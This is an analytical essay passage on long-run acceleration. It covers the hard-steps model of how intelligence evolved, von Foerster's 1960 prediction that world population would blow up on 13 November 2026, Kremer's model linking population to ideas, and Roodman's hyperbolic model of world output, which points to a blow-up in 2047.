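The dates are evidence against very fast transitions but not against slow ones. If eukaryotes usually took a hundred million years to evolve, it would be odd that they took about two billion here. But average times of a trillion years and a million trillion years fit the record equally well, because in either case observers would find that the transition had happened on their planet. With all four transitions included, the prior probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence was 18 per cent. Taking the dates into account reduced this to 0.03 per cent.

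This is good evidence that the whole sequence was unlikely, if each transition could have happened at any time after the previous one. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that only the prior can distinguish long waits from absurdly long ones, so their most extreme odds, such as less than one in a trillion, depend heavily on it. The three-transition version gives even a 10 per cent weight to a better than one-in-ten chance of intelligence only if the prior rules out transitions that take more than about 40 billion years on average. They consider this limit unreasonably strict, because an event that needs a rare combination of many parts could take almost any length of time. However, nobody knows whether these transitions needed such a combination.

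The result also depends on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories that imply more observers. If the universe contained either ten civilisations or ten billion, our existence would favour ten billion by a billion to one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues grant that this assumption would overturn their conclusion, but it would also support any far-fetched theory with enough observers in it. Brewer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the reasoner as a random draw from the observers who exist.

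### Whether the environment set the pace

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason people think these steps improbable. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without a trace. Or the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from following, either by filling the niche or by destroying the conditions that made the step possible, as life did when it added oxygen to the air.

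The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily we could miss a repeat of an evolutionary event that seems unique. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to an ancestor that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists widely treated this as a unique event. *Paulinella* acquired a different bacterium in much the same way 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of three such species, compared with half a million species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not recognise them as a second case.

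Mills and colleagues argue that humans evolved late because the Earth took a long time to become habitable for them. The air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of the Earth's history, which probably ruled out eukaryotes and animals. Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live anywhere permanently, and the air reached that level for good only about 400 million years ago. The Earth has therefore been fit for people for about 9 per cent of its history, and we appeared fairly quickly once it was. Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

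Bacteria made the oxygen, so if their kind of photosynthesis was a lucky accident, the timing of the environmental changes was an accident too, as Carter had already argued in 2007. Mills and colleagues reply that once such photosynthesis existed, oxygen may have been bound to rise eventually. They add that the photosynthesis itself may not have been hard to evolve, though no one has shown how hard it was.

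In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson objects that the alternative to the hard-steps model doesn't explain how the candidate steps are spaced. Using figures from Mills and colleagues, the five candidates are an average of 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. The Earth will remain habitable for about as long as the average gap. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, which Hanson thinks would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

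The spacing of the candidates is less remarkable than it looks, because people chose them partly for that spacing. For example, *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) discounts several early transitions because they are too close together. Nobody chose the time remaining, so that part of Hanson's argument is stronger, but it rests on a single number.

Watson's own proposal combines the two accounts. After some steps, the planet needs time to change before the next step becomes possible. If these delays add up to D, the last step arrives on average at

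(nT + D)/(n + 1)

Watson takes T as 5.7 billion years and assumes that humans arrived 80 per cent of the way through. The best fit is four hard steps without delays, or between two and three with delays of 1.5 billion years. In the version with delays, one step is the emergence of humans, and Watson suggests oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and eukaryotes for the one or two earlier steps. Combining delays with hard steps is a sensible compromise, because the environment clearly did cause delays and the end of a delay doesn't make the next step easy.

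Telescopes may settle part of the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets of sufficient age should have oxygen-rich air. Watson expects that we will almost certainly find none, even if microbes are common. Chemistry without life can produce oxygen, so astronomers would also need to find a gas such as methane, which doesn't last long alongside oxygen. Evidence that one of the steps happened twice on Earth would show that it was not astronomically unlikely. Better dates for when each step first became possible would show how long evolution then took to achieve it.

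Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also predict that most observers should live near red dwarf stars, unless something makes planets there at least 10,000 times less suitable than Earth. Red dwarfs last about a trillion years, which would give hard steps far more time. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) also concludes that red dwarfs don't produce observers, and rejects luck, by a factor of about 1,600, as the explanation for why we orbit a different kind of star. But it reasons from the same fact about our star, so it isn't an independent test of the prediction. Climate models of red dwarf planets would provide one.

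### Brains, crows and elephants

Even if animals are rare in the universe, evolution might favour intelligence once they exist. Large animals tend to have large brains whatever their abilities, so palaeontologists compare brain size with body size. In the early 1980s the palaeontologist Dale Russell estimated that the highest relative brain size had doubled about every 34 million years. Hanson later used this figure for an early growth mode (a long period of exponential growth with its own doubling time). Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for aliens in 1960, saw the growth of brains as strong evidence that a planet with life will produce many intelligent species if it has enough time.

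Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, replies that any species that picks its own most extreme feature will find a trend leading up to itself, as elephants would if they charted the length of their ancestors' noses. Chislenko made a similar point about people who pick the technology that is about to peak. On a scale of relative brain size where the average living mammal scores 1, the common ancestor of humans, hoofed mammals and carnivores scored about 0.2 some 85 million years ago. Our line has since reached about 8, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores about 1, while most lineages have hardly changed. Russell's figure describes the highest scorers, and the highest score can keep rising without any general tendency because more lineages have had more time to vary.

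Convergence would be better evidence, because a trait that evolves repeatedly in separate lineages is probably useful. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has collected many examples. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight, and both marsupials and placental mammals produced sabre-toothed predators. Intelligence follows a somewhat similar pattern. Crows use tools, although the last common ancestor of birds and humans lived about 310 million years ago and had a small brain. Octopuses use tools too, and their last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny marine worm. Mills and colleagues conclude that most mental differences between humans and other animals are differences of degree.

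Lineweaver answers that these lineages were not really independent, because they inherited the same genetic machinery from billions of years of shared history. This is a good reason not to extend the pattern to other planets, but it doesn't rule out a tendency among animals on Earth. A stronger objection is that no other species has developed advanced technology. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without doing so. Since humans appeared, they may have kept other species out of this niche, and perhaps drove the Neanderthals to extinction, but that can't explain why no species filled it earlier.

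*Children of time* offers the explanation that the preconditions for human-like intelligence all arose within the last 102 million years or so, as life diversified, and that the chance of such intelligence has been rising ever since. On this view, the step from animals to people was probably not the bottleneck. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, and therefore considers our arrival unlikely. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) identifies symbolic language as the difficult step. We can't decide between these views from the fossil record, because it contains only one technological species. The record supports a modest tendency towards cleverness in some groups of animals, but provides almost no evidence about a tendency towards technology.

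### From large brains to superhuman AI

Even a strong tendency towards large brains would not be a tendency towards superhuman AI. Dolphins have large brains, but they have no hands and live in water, where they can't light a fire. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years and spent about 95 per cent of that time without farming, so having a human brain was evidently not enough to start rapid technological progress.

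Observer selection also means that every past step needed to produce us must have succeeded, or we would not be here to observe the result. It doesn't guarantee that the next step will succeed, since people can observe the universe without ever building superhuman AI. Anyone who expects machines to continue the run of successes from cells to animals to humans is therefore relying on a record that leaves out the failures.

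The same reasoning doesn't support the view that superhuman AI is impossible. If intelligence is rare in the universe because the evolution of eukaryotes was a fluke, that fluke has already happened on Earth and doesn't make computers harder to improve. Hanson expects that if our descendants ever spread visibly through space, they will probably do so in far less than a million years, which is too little time for another of Carter's hard steps.

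## World population and the forecast for 13 November 2026

World population is a clearer test of acceleration than milestones or brain sizes because it is a simple count and has a dated forecast published 66 years in advance. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

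### Fitting the curve

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Biologists usually assumed that growth slows as a population fills its environment, because crowded animals compete for food. This is true of fruit flies in milk bottles, but von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate, and so can form coalitions instead of competing. Eventually humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is a stronger player, so the growth rate should rise with population, which makes growth hyperbolic. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*, sees this faith in human ingenuity as the paper's departure from Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow its food.

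The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted a curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. Because the exponent is almost 1, the formula comes close to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. In 1900, 127 years before the blow-up date, it gives 1.5 billion people. The scale effect B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so each doubling takes half of the time that remains. (The paper prints 0.445 instead of a half, which contradicts its own equation.)

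The typical gap between the curve and the 24 estimates was 7 per cent, and the blow-up date had a stated error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day meant nothing. The decimal in 2026.87 falls in the middle of November. *Ingenious* (UIAA, 2020), a profile from the university's alumni association, confirms that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said "It was a joke" in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

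Von Foerster and colleagues also estimated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, population differs from the lists of milestones, where the memory rule puts the blow-up date in the compiler's own time. But von Foerster and colleagues did not publish these calculations, and Charlemagne would have needed modern scholars' estimates of the population of his own time. Those estimates have since changed. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, whereas the economist Michael Kremer used 170 million in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

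### What happened after 1960

The table compares the formula's results with actual population figures. These are United Nations estimates, except the 1990 figure, which is from the US Census Bureau.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth over the next decade | Actual yearly growth over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
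| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |

For thirty years the formula's predictions were too low. Willms, a mathematician at Bishop's University, points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the forecast date, the population was still larger than predicted. The formula overtook the actual population soon afterwards, and by 2010 it was nearly four billion too high. Even if we move the blow-up date to 2032, the latest year within the stated error, and leave the other constants alone, the formula's figure for 2010 is still too high, at 8.3 billion.

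The formula began to fail in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, because a hyperbola needs a rising growth rate and the actual rate peaked in that decade. By then population was so far ahead of the curve that the curve took another quarter of a century to catch up. The two lines agreed closely in the mid-1990s because they were crossing. Retrospectives therefore tend to date the failure later, to the 1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise considers it right until that decade.

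Later fits also moved the date. In 2001, Johansen and Sornette put the blow-up in 2052, 25 years later than von Foerster's date. They used a somewhat different kind of curve, so the comparison isn't exact, but the shift fits the pattern of Kelly's travelling mirage.

### Forecast, warning or joke

As the November 2026 date approached, von Foerster's paper returned to the news. The economist Javier Birchenall published *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* in *Science*. According to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), Birchenall's article credits von Foerster's paper with a modelling innovation and some successful predictions before its ultimate failure. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, thinks Birchenall missed the joke. Rocha says von Foerster never believed in the date, but wanted to show that people should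 curb population growth before the planet's limits did, and that past data are a poor guide to systems that can adapt.

MacEachern (2026), who went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found signs of both earnestness and showmanship. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he and his co-authors had planned to say that humanity would "choke" to death before changing it to the funnier "squeezed". Yet he seriously defended the article against critical letters, and once wrote a withering reply to a letter before learning that its author was joking too. Readers at the time were also unsure how seriously to take the article. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced the prediction as the work of "earnest and scholarly equations".

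The article supports Rocha's account of what von Foerster and his co-authors wanted. Its last page calls for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, which would cut the birth rate by about half and the average family to just over two children. Cohen's remark that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children" is therefore true of the equation but not of the paper. But von Foerster and his co-authors called for control without predicting it. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to establish and would become more so with time. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half, which is about what they called for.

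Whether they were joking matters little for the test, because they fitted the curve to real estimates and it then failed to match data they could not have seen.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that cooperation makes growth accelerate, but they were electrical engineers and built no economic model. Kremer built one, a feedback loop in which ideas increase the food supply, more food supports more people, and more people have more ideas.

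It begins with production on a fixed amount of land. If A is the level of technology and p is population, total output is

Y = A·p^α

where α is between 0 and 1. Each extra worker adds less than the last, because everyone shares the same land. Income per person is output divided by population:

y = A·p^(α−1)

Kremer then assumes, as Malthus did, that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. A better plough makes people richer for a while, but they have more surviving children, who crowd the land until income is back where it started. If α is two thirds, a 10 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports 33 per cent more people at the same income. Independent evidence supports this part of the model. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries between the years 1 and 1500, and found that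 those with better technology and more productive land tended to have denser populations but not higher incomes.

The other half of the loop concerns invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An idea also costs the same to discover whether ten people use it or ten million, so the whole population can share it. Twice as many people therefore make technology improve twice as fast. With g for each person's research productivity, its growth rate is

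(dA/dt)/A = g·p

Since population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as the technology that feeds it, the two halves combine into

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1 − α)]·p

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect of 1, almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting population data. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of the number of people, population would grow only exponentially.

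To test the model, Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BC to 1990, divided them into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each with the growth rate that followed. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.524 percentage points of annual growth, with a standard error of 0.026. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounted for 92 per cent of the variation. At the 1960 population of three billion, the line gives growth of 1.6 per cent a year and a blow-up date of about 2023. This does not independently confirm von Foerster's date, because both fits describe much the same history.

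The figure of 92 per cent depends heavily on the last two centuries, when both population and growth were far higher than before. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the coefficient hardly changed, at 0.504, but the share of variation explained fell to 62 per cent. His estimates of the scale effect ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960. But the acceleration started long before industrialisation. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before farming, by 0.037 per cent from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent from then until 1600. The early numbers are rough, and some historians have more basic doubts about them that Kremer's statistics cannot resolve.

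Postwar technological growth is evidence against the idea that technology sped up by itself and population merely followed. Kremer calculated that, to reproduce the population record without any help from the number of people, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but no such increase occurred.

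### Regions that the sea cut off

A curve through world population can't show that people cause ideas, because the world has only one history. Kremer found something closer to an experiment in regions that were cut off from each other around 10,000 BC, when the ice caps melted and rising seas flooded the land bridges between them. Their inhabitants had almost no contact until after Columbus. If the regions all started with similar technology and the same population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have progressed faster.

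| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

By 1500 the level of technology followed the order of land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australia's people were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

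This comparison is the best evidence for the link between people and ideas, because it doesn't depend on a smooth curve through uncertain dates. But it covers only four or five cases, and a large continent has other advantages, such as a greater variety of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the densities themselves. It puts the density of the Americas at less than a sixth of the real figure, and it matches the Old World only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in Kremer's regression. Kremer suggests that differences in land quality and errors in the early estimates may explain part of the discrepancy.

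### How falling fertility broke the loop

Kremer's simple model cannot hold for long. It adds 0.524 percentage points to annual population growth for each billion people, so a world of ten billion would grow by more than 5 per cent a year. At that rate it would double every 13 years, before its children had grown up. His fuller version therefore limits how fast population can respond to better technology. In that version, technology improves faster and faster until births can no longer keep up, and people then get richer.

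Wealth then changes how many children they have. At low incomes, extra money means that more children survive. As incomes rise further, parents' time becomes worth more, especially as women's wages rise, and children need a longer education, so people have smaller families. Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. In Kremer's model, the acceleration causes this transition, which stops population growth without famine. This is a good explanation, but he published it about thirty years after growth had peaked, so it was not a successful forecast.

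Rising technology may not have been enough to start the change. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) simulated a similar loop and found that better institutions also mattered, above all those that let inventors keep more of the value of their ideas. If so, population growth alone did not determine when incomes took off.

Some of von Foerster's readers understood that his equation left out women's ability to choose how many children to have. In November 1960 a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was unwillingly pregnant in middle age, wrote to him that if women could have only the children they wanted, the problem of overpopulation "would soon be regulated". MacEachern found the letter in von Foerster's archive, along with a reply agreeing with all of it. Fertility has since fallen below just over two children per family, and according to IFLScience's *Has The World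 Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), the average woman in the world now probably has too few children to replace her generation. Population is still rising because so many people are young. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, reports that low- and middle-income countries account for most of the recent decline in fertility, so it is no longer confined to rich countries.

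In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (SSC Podcast, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that for most of history, more wealth meant more food, more people and therefore more inventors. Industry broke this loop by using wealth to produce machines instead of more people. A tractor can do the work of many farmhands, but it can't invent anything. Once wealth stopped producing more people, the growth of the world economy, which had been accelerating along with population, levelled off too. Forecasts that extended the old curve to a Singularity in the early twenty-first century therefore relied on a trend that had already ended.

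Alexander labels the essay "very speculative", and the year in its title is too exact, since population growth kept up with the formula until the 1970s. The argument also has a gap. Population has nearly tripled since 1960, so by Kremer's simple equation, technology should now be improving almost three times as fast as it did then, but income growth has not sped up to match. A likely reason is that new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which Kremer allowed for in a more general version of his equation. He estimated how much harder ideas get by assuming that technology grows at 2 per cent a year and population at 1 per cent. His result implies that technology grows at twice the rate of population in the long run.

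If that is right, Alexander understated the case. In a world whose population stopped growing, progress would gradually slow rather than hold steady, although training a larger share of people as researchers could delay the slowdown.

The link from wealth to researchers failed because richer parents chose to have fewer children, but this doesn't break the link from researchers to ideas. Alexander ends his essay by suggesting that AI could restore the link from wealth to researchers, if money could buy machines that do research.

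## World output since 10,000 BCE

Population stopped growing hyperbolically because richer parents had fewer children, but they spent their extra income on other things, including schools, machines and research. Output may therefore be a better guide than population to how much a society can invent, and its trend could still point to a blow-up after population growth has slowed. The most thorough study of this is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), by a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. It models gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and its median blow-up date is 2047. Roodman finished the paper in June 2020 and posted it to arXiv in May 2026.

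### The data

Gross world product is population multiplied by income per person. These are some of Roodman's figures, with money in dollars at 1990 prices.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | Gross world product (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 |
| 1 | 168 | $467 | $78 |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 |
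| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 |
| 1960 | 3,042 | $2,764 | $8,407 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 |

For population before 1500, Roodman used the same historical atlas as Kremer, so the early part of the curve is not new evidence. For income he relied mostly on the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put bare subsistence at $400 a year. Roodman used that figure for 10,000 BCE and Maddison's own estimates for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards. For the years between these dates, he assumed that incomes rose and fell with population. This is sometimes wrong. Historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer, but in Roodman's series average income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of the paper, doubts that such old figures can reveal the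 shape of early growth at all.

Output also grew for different reasons before and after 1820. From 10,000 BCE to 1820, it rose about 460-fold, while population rose 260-fold and income per person less than doubled. From 1820 to 2019, output rose about 100-fold, while population rose sevenfold and income per person nearly fourteenfold. A smooth curve fitted to output therefore combines a very long period of growth driven mainly by population with a short period driven mainly by income per person.

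### A hyperbola with shocks

Roodman started from the hyperbolic law that von Foerster used and added two terms:

dy = (s·y^(1+B) + δ·y)·dt + σ·y^(1+B/2)·dW

Here y is gross world product and dt is a very short interval of time. In the familiar s term, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy if the scale effect B is above zero. The δ term adds or removes a constant percentage each year. It is normally negative and represents depreciation, as tools wear out, workers die and people sometimes forget how to do things. dW is a random change, positive or negative, drawn anew at every instant, and σ sets its size.

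Depreciation creates a size threshold. An economy below it loses more each year than it gains and tends to shrink, while one above it tends to grow faster and faster. Because of the shocks, neither outcome is certain from any starting point.

The shocks matter because their effects last. A plague makes the economy smaller, and a smaller economy grows more slowly, which delays the blow-up. The delay is longer if growth was already slow. With B at 0.55, losing a tenth of output postpones the blow-up by about 1,100 years if growth is 0.01 per cent a year, and by about 11 years if growth is 1 per cent. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) describes simulated histories that all start from the same point and obey the same equation, yet one economy blows up before 3000 BCE and others have not done so by 5000 CE.

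Kremer's method only partly accounted for this. It predicted growth in each period from the actual population at the start, so it included the effects of earlier shocks. But it ignored how a shock early in a period affects growth during the rest of it, and some periods lasted thousands of years. Roodman simulated 10,000 histories with a known B of 0.552 and estimated B from them using both methods. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.136 with Kremer's, so Roodman's method is much more precise if the model is right.

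Roodman chose the form of the model's random term because it makes the equation solvable with a formula that financial economists already used, and he acknowledges that it may misjudge how random history is. It seems to overstate the randomness of recent times. With his fitted values, a typical yearly shock is about half a per cent of output in 10,000 BCE and about 10 per cent in 2019. In his own data, yearly growth between 2000 and 2019 stayed between −0.7 and 5.8 per cent.

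### Why the curve points to 2047

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data. Two go back a million years, using very rough guesses about early humans. He also varied whether the data included every year after 1950 or roughly one year in ten.

| Data start | Data after 1950 | Scale effect B (standard error) | Median blow-up date (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) |
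| 1,000,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) |

He mildly prefers the last version because it starts after people had developed language, which let ideas spread much faster, and because it leaves out most business-cycle fluctuations, which can make long-run acceleration look weaker. In this version, depreciation is too small to distinguish from zero.

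With B at 0.55, the growth rate rises by about 47 per cent whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. This acceleration is milder than the one von Foerster and Kremer found in population, but it still implies infinite output at a finite date. The fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that the economy never blows up after 2019, although Roodman had hoped that the shocks would make a blow-up merely possible.

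A constant growth rate with random shocks fits far worse in all four versions, and Roodman's tests reject it decisively. This is strong evidence that growth has sped up over the last 12,000 years, but much weaker evidence that it did so smoothly, because the tests do not include the main alternatives, such as Hanson's series of separate exponential phases.

The million-year version starts with 125,000 people producing $50 million a year. This is below the threshold of about $77 million, and the model gives them a 98 per cent chance of never taking off. Only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman says observer selection could explain why we find ourselves in such an unlikely history. He also thinks the model is surely incomplete, which is the likelier explanation, given that it applies the same equation before and after the invention of language.

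Errors in the ancient figures would not change the date much, at least if they all go in the same direction. When Roodman cut the early figures, by almost two thirds for 10,000 BCE and by less for later years, the date moved to 2050. When he raised them by a similar factor, it moved to 2043. He also tried a series by the economist Brad De Long, who assumed that official statistics miss a fourfold gain from better and more varied goods between 1800 and 2000. De Long's series, which ends in 2000, gave a blow-up in 2022. Roodman's own series gave one in 2031 when he cut it off at the same year.

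With data up to 2000, Roodman's series pointed to a blow-up in 2031, and with data up to 2019 it pointed to 2047. The date receded by sixteen years in nineteen, so the world got only three years closer to it. We would expect this if the date were the kind of mirage that Kelly described.

### Population and income separately

The model gives very different results for the two components of output. Using population alone, Roodman estimated a B of 0.56 and a median blow-up date of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The date is later because fertility has fallen.

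The model gives an absurd result when fitted to income per person. Incomes hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose sharply, so the model needs a very strong scale effect, 1.7, to account for the recent rise. But if that scale effect had operated since 10,000 BCE, incomes should have taken off almost at once. In the median simulated history, income per person becomes infinite before 6600 BCE. The same happens with incomes in France, which Roodman used to represent the most advanced economies.

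He replies that income per person is the wrong quantity for this kind of model, because people invest a share of their total output in farms, machines and research, whereas income per person is only a ratio and can't be invested. This is a fair reason to prefer total output, but the good fit may still be partly luck. Total output looks like a single accelerating process only because incomes happened to take off shortly before population growth slowed.

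### Where the fit fails

Most of the data lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories that the model simulates from 10,000 BCE. This is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because Roodman fitted the model to those same data. He therefore also tested it out of sample by fitting it only to the data before a given year and checking how well it predicted that year's output.

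Roodman's model tends to underestimate output during the Industrial Revolution and overestimate it in recent decades. When Roodman used data up to 1700 to predict output in 1820, actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those predictions included some industrial growth. In 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019, output was at low percentiles. In the version fitted to all the data, the percentiles fall steadily from 1960 onwards. If the model were right, high and low percentiles would come in no particular order, so a run of high ones followed by a run of low ones is a sign that the model leaves something out.

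A short calculation shows how large the recent discrepancy is. Without shocks or depreciation, the growth rate is s·y^B, and the time left until the blow-up is

1 / (B × growth rate)

With B at 0.55, a blow-up in 2047, 28 years after 2019, requires growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. The world economy actually grew by about 3 per cent, and at that rate the formula puts the blow-up 61 years away, in about 2080. The model overestimates current growth because it calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy and does not directly use recent growth rates.

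### Growth since 2019

The data ended seven years ago. The table compares actual growth since then with the smooth path from output in 2019 to infinity in 2047.

| Year | Growth on the path to 2047 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.8% | −2.7% |
| 2021 | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| 2022 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 2024 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| 2026 | 8.8% | 3.1% (forecast) |
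| Total since 2019 | 68% | 23% |

The actual figures up to 2024 come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025). The last two come from the October 2026 edition, which 后 (2026) summarises in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) calls the 3.1 per cent expected for 2026 "still sluggish". These figures, like Roodman's, adjust for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) implies a total of only about 19 per cent.

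The pandemic explains some of the shortfall but not most of it. From 2022 to 2026 the economy grew by about 3.4 per cent a year, less than half the rate on the path to 2047, along which growth was supposed to speed up.

Even so, these seven years alone don't refute the model. It allows such large shocks that the fitted values give roughly a one-in-six chance of growth this slow. But the model was already overestimating growth before 2019, and it has done so again since. Starting the fitted model from output in 2026 instead of 2019 moves the median date to about 2051, and refitting it to the new data would probably move the date further.

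### Roodman's defence

Roodman presents the model as an outside view. He does not believe that output will become infinite, and 2047 is not his own forecast. The term "outside view" comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A forecaster taking an inside view predicts an outcome from the details of the case, as when a builder estimates how long each stage of a house will take. The builder could instead take an outside view by looking at how long similar houses have taken. Kahneman and Tversky found that people forecast better when they also consider the outside view.

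Roodman concludes that we should take the possibility of another large economic change more seriously than the usual inside view of the world economy suggests. On that view, growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less, because population growth is slowing, poor countries can't keep catching up with rich ones for ever, and US income per person has grown by a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. But someone who reasoned this way before farming or industry would have missed the most important economic changes in history.

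The long-run record of world output is a persuasive reason to consider a wider range of outcomes, but a less persuasive reason to expect acceleration. We have only one world history, and a forecast based on it depends on how much of it we count. Growth has usually sped up over the past 12,000 years but has not over the last 60, and a forecaster could reasonably treat those 60 years as more relevant.

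Roodman's second argument is that economists find it easier to explain acceleration than steady growth. To illustrate this, Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation, every input grows by as many units as the economy produced.

After one generation there are two units of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skill doubles output, and doubling the quality of technology doubles it again, to 4. Each input then grows from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. The first generation multiplied output by 4 and the second by 9, and the third would multiply it by 49. Growth speeds up because of technology, which everyone can share.

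Robert Solow's standard model of economic growth avoids this result by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates regardless of output. It produces steady growth only because that assumption is built in. When Roodman let output affect every input, the economy almost always either dwindled or exploded. He also notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, which makes the steady growth of incomes over the same period even harder to explain. He suggests that the steady period may be only a pause of a century or so.

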